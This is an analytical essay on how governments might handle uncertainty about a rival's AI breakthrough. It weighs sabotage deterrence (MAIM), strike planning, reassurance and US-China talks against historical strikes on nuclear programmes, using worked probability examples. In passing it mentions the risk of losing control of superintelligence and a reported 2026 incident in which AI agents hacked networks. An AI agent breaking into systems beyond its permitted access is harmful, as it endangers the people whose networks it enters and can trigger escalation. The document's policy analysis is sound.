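Since 2025, researchers have proposed policies other than racing and pausing for a government that fears a rival's AI. It could threaten to sabotage dangerous projects, plan for strikes, hurry through the uncertain period, prepare to live with a breakthrough, or promise not to abuse one. Every proposal depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so a government's choice among them depends partly on how it handles that uncertainty.

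### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already entering a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. A state that rushes to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) endangers its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin.

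The three reject the main alternatives. They think a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. An American crash programme to build superintelligence first would be easy to see by satellite, and they expect China would act against it rather than wait and submit to American control.

A threat deters only if the rival believes it. In the running example, suppose the state has threatened a strike, the rival has carried on regardless, and the estimates are still *p* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.05. Striking would then lose the state 22.5, while backing down would lose it 15, and the rival can work this out too. The threat would be more believable if the state put *p* above 0.30 by then. It would also be more believable if the state used maxmin and doubted only its estimate of *p*, because a strike would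 then lose 35 and waiting 40. A government known to fear the worst about its rival's technology can therefore make a more convincing threat than a level-headed one. A state that has already hardened makes a weaker threat, since it would need *p* above 0.50 for a strike to be worth adding.

Even a credible threat might not work. Suppose preparing it adds 2 to the loss, a deterred rival gives up entirely, and a defiant one faces a strike with the odds in the table. The expected loss is then 2 + (1 − *t*) × 22.5, where *t* is the chance that the threat succeeds. This is lower than the expected loss from hardening only if *t* is above 0.47, or above 0.51 with *p* and *q* at the top of their ranges. So the proposal needs roughly an even chance of success whether the government averages its estimates or plans for the worst. At Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent, the expected loss is about 19,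 which is worse than doing nothing.

### When to carry out the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk, which leaves the decision to the most alarmed rival. If three rivals each had a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would attack it would be about 27 percent. Having more rivals watch a project therefore strengthens deterrence but also raises the risk of a mistaken attack.

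Nobody has said what counts as unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, open-ended problems that a technical fix can't settle. Thresholds are hard to define partly because AI programmes grow in small steps. Suppose *p* starts at 0.15 and rises by two percentage points a month as the rival adds chips and trains larger models. A Bayesian state that could only strike or wait would begin to prefer a strike in the eighth month if *q* is 0.05, in the 13th if *q* is 0.10, and in the 28th if *q* is 0.25. A maxmin state that doubted only *p* would already have struck. To know how far it could safely go, the rival would have to guess the state's intelligence estimates, its fear of war and its decision rule.

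A threshold could also be far too low. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk of losing control of AI close to that level. They mean this as a limit for builders, but if a frightened rival used it as the trigger for sabotage, a project with a 1 percent chance of disaster would be more than 3,000 times over the threshold. MAIM would then justify preventive action at a lower probability than the one percent doctrine does.

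Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make the standoff safer by making clear how they would escalate, so that nobody misreads a limited act of sabotage as the start of a war, and by building datacentres far from cities. They also suggest using the threat of sabotage to win inspections, which would let rivals distinguish a project that aims at dominance from a site running ordinary consumer services. AI inspectors might eventually report whether a site was training a forbidden model without revealing anything else about it.

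Inspections would help most, because they would replace guesses about *p* with evidence. But MAIM's attraction was that it required no lengthy treaty negotiations, and agreeing on who may inspect which datacentres would probably take a lot of negotiation.

### Planning for a strike

CNAS published Jacob Stokes's report on 27 August 2026, and within days newspapers were presenting it as a call for military action. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is a typical headline. The recommendations in the report's summary are milder. Besides the exercise on intervening, Stokes recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

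Stokes doesn't estimate *p*, but assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and follows the two countries through four phases: both are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it alone, and both have it. The report's advice on strikes therefore applies when *p* is close to 1. In the running example, if a breakthrough is certain, waiting loses 100, while a strike and hardening both lose 65 at a *q* of 0.05. At any higher value of *q*, a strike loses more than hardening.

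Bombing datacentres would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to the report, as quoted by the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* as less worried about cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

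Much depends on that judgement about retaliation. If a cyberattack costs 4, cuts the chance of a breakthrough by a quarter and has a 0.02 chance of escalating, it beats waiting once *p* exceeds 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the strike in the table. If the chance of escalation might be as high as 0.15, a cautious government would need *p* above 0.76 to prefer the attack to waiting. Hardening is better than the cyberattack in both cases.

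At an online event in early September, Stokes usefully added that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start assessing what intelligence would justify such action, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. This suits an expected-utility approach, because officials would know the threshold before the evidence arrived. But the exercise would be lopsided if the agencies asked only what evidence would show that China was close to a breakthrough, and not what evidence would show that Beijing would hold back after an attack.

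The same article quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who called it extremely reckless to strike datacentres over how China might or might not use them. Hartung in effect takes peace as the default and treats uncertainty as a reason not to attack. That is reasonable for a strike between nuclear powers, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to take less drastic precautions.

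华侨网 accepts that a think tank's report is not government policy, but complains that discussing strikes so openly creates a hostile atmosphere. The complaint has some merit, because officials in Beijing may take a Washington analyst's plan for an unlikely case as evidence of how likely an American attack is. In the stag hunt, a maxmin government attacks once it can't rule out that the chance of being attacked is above one half, so public planning could lead a frightened rival to attack even if nobody in Washington wanted a strike.

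Preparing to steal a Chinese AGI works more like hardening than prevention, because it would not stop a breakthrough but might shorten the period in which China alone had the technology. According to 华侨网, Stokes concedes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies organised themselves to steal technical secrets. A government that wanted this option would have to start building it while *p* was still uncertain.

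### Why states may hold back anyway

MAIM depends on a threatened state being willing to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that one would. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

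Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

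Their reasons for restraint differ in how long they would last. The danger of nuclear retaliation would remain after a breakthrough became likely, and it would give a government reason to hold back under any of the decision rules. A government that puts *p* near zero because superintelligence sounds fanciful will also wait under every rule, but it may change its mind quickly after one alarming report and have no plan for what to do next. Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of their own AI.

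They describe another danger that comes from poor measurement. AI is harder to measure than aircraft and missiles, which are easy to count, so each side may reach its own conclusion about how AI affects the balance of power, and both could enter a war expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already broken into its systems. Ambiguity aversion would reduce this danger only if governments admitted that their chances in a war were highly uncertain, because a cautious government would then judge its chances by the low end of a wide range.

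*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, at the high extreme among estimates of how likely preventive conflict is, and work led by Zachary Burdette of the RAND Corporation at the low extreme. In a 2025 RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judge preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. They also argue that uncertainty could either increase or reduce the pressure to act.

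In the running example, doubt about *p* increases the pressure and doubt about *q* reduces it. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is more reassuring about any given year than about a long rivalry. If the chance of a preventive war were 1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent over a decade.

### Ending the uncertainty sooner

In "Racing Toward Clarity", the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers of artificial general intelligence come largely from the long period of technological ambiguity before it arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. Faster development, on this view, could make the world more stable by ending that period sooner. The essay appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND.

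The reasoning works best if the danger builds up month by month. A 2 percent chance each month that one side misreads the other and attacks adds up to 22 percent over one year and 38 percent over two, so halving the uncertain period nearly halves the risk. But if racing doubles the monthly chance to 4 percent, the total over one year is 39 percent and the gain disappears. Kreps's conclusion therefore depends on how much speed adds to the danger, which is itself ambiguous. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development already drives developers to cut corners and could bring catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

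Speeding up the race would also have to make the situation clearer. CNAS warns that its four phases may blur together. If they do, a faster race might leave governments just as confused, with less time to interpret each new model.

Some of the doubt that Kreps wants to remove may be preventing war. If everyone could see that one state was about to pull far ahead, the other would face the commitment problem at its worst, and Rendall and colleagues expect a strike to be most likely in that case. *Peaceful Uncertainty* found that states that aren't sure a shift in power will last fight less often than states that know it will.

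In the running example, a maxmin government gains nothing from learning *p* because it already plans as if the news will be bad. Kreps's proposal therefore appeals more to a government that averages its estimates.

### Riding out a breakthrough

The RAND strategy AGI Rideout doesn't depend on knowing how AGI will arrive. Frelinger and Mueller fear an all-out race in which each side believes that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid strategic disaster and leave leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. Borrowing from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, they propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons.

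This is close to hardening, which does best in the running example under maxmin, minimax regret and the plain average. As with self-insurance, ambiguity aversion usually strengthens the case for it, though Bewley's rule is the main exception.

The strategy assumes that preparation works. If hardening has a chance *h* of cutting the damage from 100 to 60 and otherwise achieves nothing, it beats waiting only when *h* exceeds 0.125/*p*. At the best estimate of *p*, the government must be 83 percent confident that hardening will work. At *p* = 0.40, it needs only 31 percent confidence. A government that assumes the worst about its rival can therefore accept more doubtful defences, though a consistent pessimist would doubt the defences as well.

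Hardening could protect hospitals and power grids, and perhaps blunt new weapons, but it would do little against some kinds of breakthrough, such as one that makes a rival's economy grow ten times faster. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would still be worth having in that case, if only because it avoids a war on top of the other losses.

A resilience strategy also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty to keep each other exposed. They propose formal understandings against fortifying datacentres, because even rumours of fortification could frighten a rival. A resilient AI ecosystem could look like fortification. A government that adopted both strategies would have to defend its hospitals and electricity while leaving its most advanced training sites open to sabotage,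 which a defence ministry seems unlikely to accept.

### Reassuring the side that fears a breakthrough

A leading state can also be the one that others fear. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning destroy their sovereignty. If this worked, the adversaries would have less reason to attack. The proposal is meant to serve American interests, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

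Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have argued the opposite, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest accept that full reassurance is very difficult if an adversary is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. But real adversaries are likely to doubt whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether Washington would use it to trample them. The more they doubt the first two, the less reassurance they need about the third.

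Suppose an adversary would risk preventive war only if it put the chance of being trampled above 10 percent. If it is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage, Washington must make it 90 percent confident of American restraint. If it instead sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that America would reach it if so, the chance of America gaining the advantage is 25 percent. Washington then has to make it only 60 percent confident of restraint.

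The relief is smaller for a maxmin rival, which plans for the worst. Suppose it can't rule out an 80 percent chance that the advantage is possible and a 90 percent chance that America will reach it if it is. The worst-case chance that America gains the advantage is then 72 percent, and the rival needs to be 86 percent confident of American restraint. Patell and Guest's argument is therefore much stronger for a Bayesian rival than for a maxmin one, and Washington may not know which it faces.

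Patell and Guest give two further reasons why promises can fail. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had a decisive advantage, then break its word. Voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states might no longer have the power to.

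The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change when its leaders do. Suppose an adversary is 95 percent confident that the present American government would be restrained, and gives each later government a 10 percent chance of being aggressive. The chance of an aggressive government at some point is 31 percent after three more changes of government and 44 percent after five. In the example with even odds, where the adversary can tolerate 40 percent, it would be reassured over three changes but not over five. Reassurance is therefore easier if the adversary expects to catch up eventually, because it needs to trust American restraint only until then.

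Patell and Guest look for commitments that are harder to reverse than a promise. Some would give a government more to lose by breaking its word. Others, which they call *foreclosure guarantees*, would make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. Their nearer-term options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, limiting some capabilities through hardware, and changing the rules on who in government may use powerful AI and under what procedures. More speculative ideas, such as escrow arrangements, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

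American companies, not the government, are building the most powerful AI systems, but an adversary may see little difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Careless boasts by a company could therefore undo some of the reassurance that diplomats offer.

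Transparency can also undermine reassurance that depends on uncertainty. If inspections showed Beijing that the United States was closer to a breakthrough than it had thought, raising its estimate of the chance of an American advantage from 0.5 to 0.9, the adversary in the first calculation would need 78 percent confidence in American restraint instead of 60 percent. Openness about capabilities is safest when the government also makes commitments about how it will use them.

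### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments began creating ways to exchange such information in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

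The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

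An incident channel mainly addresses the risk of escalation. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory's network in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or sabotage. A trusted line to Washington could keep a false alarm from leading to war.

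The channel could also make a deliberate strike look less risky to a government considering one. If officials thought it would help them contain the aftermath, they might lower the top of their range for *q* from 0.25 to 0.10. The worst case for a strike would then fall from 55 to 40, the same as for waiting. This danger seems modest, because a channel built for accidents would probably do little to calm a country whose datacentres had just been bombed. But officials should not treat a hotline as evidence that an attack would be safe.

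Narrowing the range of *p* requires evidence about the rival's programme, which the dialogue could provide if the two sides exchanged counts of advanced chips, gave notice of very large training runs or allowed visits to datacentres. Even imperfect inspections could be enough. Suppose inspectors had a 60 percent chance of detecting a programme heading for a breakthrough and never raised a false alarm. A clean report would lower the range for *p* from 0.02–0.40 to about 0.01–0.21. With *q* at 0.05, waiting would then be better than a strike at every plausible value of *p*. A detection rate of about 36 percent would be enough for a clean report to have the same result.

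That standard is fairly easy to meet at known sites, but inspectors could miss a secret datacentre or a new algorithm entirely. The agreements announced so far also don't provide for inspections, and a government close to a breakthrough would have the strongest reason to refuse them. Refusal would be only weak evidence that a government was close to a breakthrough, because one that wasn't might also refuse inspections to protect commercial or military secrets.

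## What governments and officials have done when probabilities were unclear

The closest precedents for a strike on a rival's AI programme are decisions about suspected nuclear weapons programmes, which leaders also made with incomplete evidence about a rival's technology and intentions. Some attacked and some held back, and in one case two allies made opposite choices on the same evidence.

### Two decisions about Iraq

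On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The evidence was open to other interpretations. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors had access to the site, and the heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both opposed the attack. Begin's case rested partly on timing. The reactor was about to start running, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so a later strike would have been much worse however close Iraq was to a bomb.

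After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a large secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a weapon. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor had turned a hesitant effort into a determined and hidden one. Defenders of the strike reply that it closed the plutonium route and that Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb anyway. No one can observe what Iraq would have done without the attack, but the programme that followed was certainly harder to monitor. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than 20.

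American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 and overestimated them in 2002. In a National Intelligence Estimate that October, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, and with moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it thought the evidence was too weak to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

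The US government could have learned more about Iraq's weapons programmes with modest effort. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American officials distrusted the result because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so hardly any finding could have changed their minds.

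In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had set up to search for Iraq's suspected weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam Hussein's refusal to admit inspectors had looked like evidence of a programme, but he told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. The United States had attacked a state that was not arming, which the model in *When do power shifts lead to war?* predicts will sometimes happen.

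The way officials described the evidence probably contributed to the decision to invade Iraq. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, argue that public officials made the intelligence seem reliable when the judgements depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. They suggest that if this had been clearer, senior people in Congress and the administration might have found regime change harder to justify, even if they still thought it likely that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction.

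Officials gave less attention to uncertainty about the war itself. Days before the invasion, Vice-President Cheney predicted that the fighting would take "weeks rather than months". American troops stayed until 2011, and about 4,500 of them died. In the running example's terms, the administration planned around the top of its range for *p* and the bottom of its range for *q*, the one-sided caution that the one percent doctrine encouraged.

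### Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed Washington photographs of a building in the Syrian desert that looked like a nuclear reactor. According to President Bush's memoir, *Decision Points*, American intelligence had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb the site. Bush refused, because he could not justify attacking a sovereign state unless his agencies would say the site was part of a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September.

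Syria did not retaliate. Israel helped by saying nothing publicly about the attack for more than a decade, which let Syria's president avoid admitting that there was anything to avenge. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and Islamic State later seized the surrounding region. These facts make the strike look wiser than it could have looked in 2007, when nobody was forecasting the rise of Islamic State.

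Bush and Olmert had different amounts to lose, so their disagreement does not show that Bush was more averse to ambiguity. In the running example, with *q* at 0.05, striking is better than waiting when *p* exceeds 0.30. That threshold falls to 0.15 for a state that would lose 200 instead of 100 from the rival's success. A neighbour and a distant ally could hold the same beliefs, average them in the same way, and still disagree about whether to attack.

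Israel began a much larger attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's capabilities were unusually well documented. IAEA inspectors had measured more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It was unclear what Iran meant to do with it. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. Israel's government argued that Iran had begun moving towards a weapon, and President Trump said publicly that Gabbard was wrong.

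Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. In an early assessment, the American military estimated with low confidence that Iran's programme had been delayed by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The attack damaged the programme but also left outsiders knowing much less about it. Conflict resumed in 2026, so the delay had not settled the dispute.

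Iran's nuclear programme is probably the best warning for anyone planning a strike on an AI programme. Outsiders knew a lot about Iran's nuclear material but still disagreed about its intentions, and inspectors could not weigh an algorithm as they can uranium. A state that bombed a rival's datacentres could lose track of what remained of the programme, as happened in Iran.

### The wider record

Famous attacks are a poor sample of how governments behave because they leave out cases in which leaders considered attacking but held back. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Three conditions made attacking or considering an attack more likely: the two states had already fought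 each other, the country seeking the weapons was highly autocratic, and the two had very different foreign policy interests.

All three measures mainly concern how threatening a nuclear-armed rival would be, rather than how sure anyone was that it would succeed. This fits the comparison of Bush and Olmert. It also suggests that fear of a rival may lead a government to decide before analysts have finished arguing about probabilities. The United States and China fought in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so they would score fairly high on these measures. However, the study covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from it how a state would treat a rival that could destroy its cities.

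In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks on nuclear programmes had a mixed record, sometimes delaying a programme. Estimating a delay requires a guess about when the target would otherwise have got the bomb, which was already ambiguous before the attack. The attack on Osirak can count as a success or a failure depending on that guess.

In two other cases, the United States considered attacking nuclear facilities and decided against it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's facilities, and sounded out Moscow about acting together. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the following month. The feared disaster did not follow, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Officials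 thought the bombing would succeed but might start a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. The United States made a deal with North Korea instead, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

In 1994 the important doubt was about *q*, and it favoured restraint. Similarly, Bas and Schub found statistically that states are on average more cautious when a war's outcome is less certain. But a government is cautious only if it recognises that the outcome is uncertain, and American leaders expected a quick victory when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

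None of the attacks in this record hit a nuclear-armed state. Iraq was fighting Iran in 1981 and could hardly open a second front, and Syria had an excuse to do nothing. A planner who used these cases to set *q* at 0.05 for a strike on a nuclear power would be generalizing from targets that had much less to retaliate with.

### Words, numbers and overconfidence

American intelligence agencies have long preferred to describe probabilities in words. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Under Army doctrine, planners had to find the action with the best chance of success but did not necessarily have to state that chance. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", though a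 plan can offer the best prospect and still not be worth carrying out.

The agencies defend their avoidance of numbers by saying that a number would make a guess look scientific. If officials are averse to ambiguity, "a 65 percent chance" should make them more willing to act than "probably", because it sounds like a known probability. Friedman and colleagues turned this into testable predictions. Numbers would raise support for proposed actions, or strengthen support for whatever the assessment already favoured, and would make officials less interested in gathering more information.

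They tested the predictions in preregistered experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Contrary to what the agencies predicted, people who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering additional information.

This does not show that officials like ambiguity, because a vague phrase hides the analyst's estimate as well as the doubt around it, and readers can interpret it to suit the plan they already favour. A figure may instead remind them how often the plan would fail. Still, a briefing that described a rival's AI breakthrough as "a serious possibility" might win more support for a strike than one that put it at 15 percent. Friedman and colleagues also defend some reluctance to act on shaky estimates. They point out that juries should not convict merely because guilt is probable if the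 evidence for that probability is unreliable, and that the use of force raises similar ethical concerns.

Respondents who estimated probabilities themselves were already overconfident, and expressing their estimates as numbers made them more so, especially those who judged least accurately. Intelligence agencies therefore face a trade-off, because numerical estimates seem to make readers more careful but the people who write them less careful.

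Training may reduce overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that they were overconfident and that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The result is encouraging, but an exercise with no stakes is easier than a crisis in which a minister has already made up their mind.

In the running example, overconfidence would make the ranges too narrow, and its effect under maxmin depends on which range shrinks. Suppose overconfident military planners cap *q* at 0.09 instead of 0.25, while the range for *p* still ends at 0.40. The worst case is then 39 for a strike and 40 for waiting, so their overconfidence leads to an attack. If the analysts of the rival's technology are equally overconfident and cap *p* at 0.25, the worst case is 31.5 for a strike and 25 for waiting, so the government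 waits.

An agency can also state a probability clearly without making clear how well it knows it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in that judgement, and note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. In the Syrian case, "low confidence" in a weapons programme could mean that the programme probably did not exist, or that it probably did but nobody had direct evidence. A Bayesian should respond very differently to those two messages, but Bush's rule that his agencies had to vouch for a weapons programme treated them alike.

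### Whether policymakers avoid unknown odds

Most experiments on ambiguity aversion use students, but officials might have learned to be comfortable with unknown odds. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested this at the 2015 Paris climate conference with 80 policymakers from 49 countries who were directly involved in the negotiations. Most were senior officials with influence over what their governments agreed to.

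The policymakers faced urns of red and black balls, as in Ellsberg's experiment, but with more than one kind of uncertainty. In one urn, they knew how many balls of each colour there were. In another, the toss of a fair coin determined the mixture. In a third, they didn't know the numbers, but two "experts" each gave an assessment of the contents. The third urn is a reasonable model of a minister's situation when two intelligence teams disagree.

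The policymakers were generally ambiguity averse. Some people may dislike unknown odds only because they handle probabilities badly, and one test of this is whether they treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Berger and Bosetti found that ambiguity-averse people did not necessarily fail this test. Country of origin and skill with numbers affected how people treated two-stage gambles, but not how they treated ambiguity. Policymakers from richer countries and those with more quantitative skill responded much like the students in a follow-up experiment.

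Todesco wrote in *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, an article for the university's own news service, that the officials do not act rationally. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that they depart from Savage's theory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein and their critics disagree about whether such departures are irrational, and these results rule out only one of the explanations that would have made the officials look foolish.

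An earlier working paper from the same research programme, Berger and Bosetti's *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), sharpens the comparison with intelligence teams. Most of its subjects, both students and policymakers, combined the stages of a two-stage gamble into a single probability when the first stage had objective odds, but not when it depended on subjective ones. For example, if a coin toss decided whether the probability of an event was 5 or 25 percent, most of them would treat it as a 15 percent chance. They would not do so if the two figures came from two experts they trusted equally. A Bayesian government ignores this distinction, which the smooth ambiguity model was built to capture.

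They also found that aversion to ambiguity declined as people's prospects improved. The exponential formula in robust control may therefore describe officials poorly, and Berger's case for early prevention may apply to them. The finding also suggests that uncertainty about a rival would trouble a state that thinks it is falling behind more than one confident of its lead, though an experiment with balls in an urn is weak evidence about how states behave.

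The weakest step is applying results from a conference to decisions made in government. Berger and Bosetti kept the gambles free of any policy context to make them easy to understand, and they acknowledge this limitation. According to the *competence hypothesis*, which Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991, people mind vague odds less on subjects they feel they understand. A general might dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents but be happy to bet on a judgement about how the enemy will respond. If so, officials would be most cautious about the rival's algorithms, which few of them understand, and least cautious about war. In the running example, this favours a strike.

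### Reactions to a rising rival

The commitment problem assumes that leaders of a declining state will consider fighting because they can't trust the rising one. Dustin Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind* tested whether ordinary people reason this way. Its survey experiments described the United States in a dispute with another country, using either invented or real events. The descriptions varied how far power was shifting, whether the United States was rising or declining, and whether the two countries had publicly committed to the existing division of territory. People chose a response and explained it in their own words.

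As the shift in power grew larger, respondents worried more about whether the other side would keep its word, and more of them supported using force. Their explanations varied much more than expected from the theory. Some reasoned about what the rival would do once it was stronger, others simply weighed costs and benefits, and some looked for alternatives to force. When the United States was the rising power, a minority wanted to exploit its new strength.

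That last result fits poorly with a simple version of the commitment problem. If most people in a rising state don't want to take advantage of the other side, the declining state may be fighting to prevent a danger it has wrongly forecast. But Tingley cites research suggesting that people see another country's growing power as a threat and rarely see their own country's that way. Chinese leaders might therefore sincerely fear an American lead in AI, even if Americans believed just as sincerely that they would never misuse it.

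Earlier public commitments reduced the effect of a large shift, although nothing in the descriptions forced either side to honour them. Tingley attributes this to a preference for consistency, meaning that people expect leaders to keep promises and dislike those who break them. In Fearon's model, such promises carry no weight. The finding makes Patell and Guest's proposals for reassurance look a little more hopeful, at least where public opinion constrains a government. Their power shift problem remains, however, because respondents who expect consistency today have not seen how a government behaves with a decisive lead.

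Tingley's respondents were members of the public, whom Tingley treats as rough stand-ins for leaders and as an influence on them. They were told how power was shifting, so the experiments test how people respond to a shift they know about. But a state that fears an AI breakthrough has to decide before it knows whether there will be one.

### Playing out an AI crisis

The nearest evidence for that situation comes from exercises. RAND's "Day After AGI" series puts 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, in the role of senior American officials advising the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group spends two hours on a crisis that develops over two turns. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours.

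One scenario, Two Moonshots, closely resembles the decision in the running example. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. RAND ran the scenario six times.

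Players first had to decide how far to believe these technical claims. Their advice then depended most on what they thought would follow if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also took options that would help American AI more seriously, even if these might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

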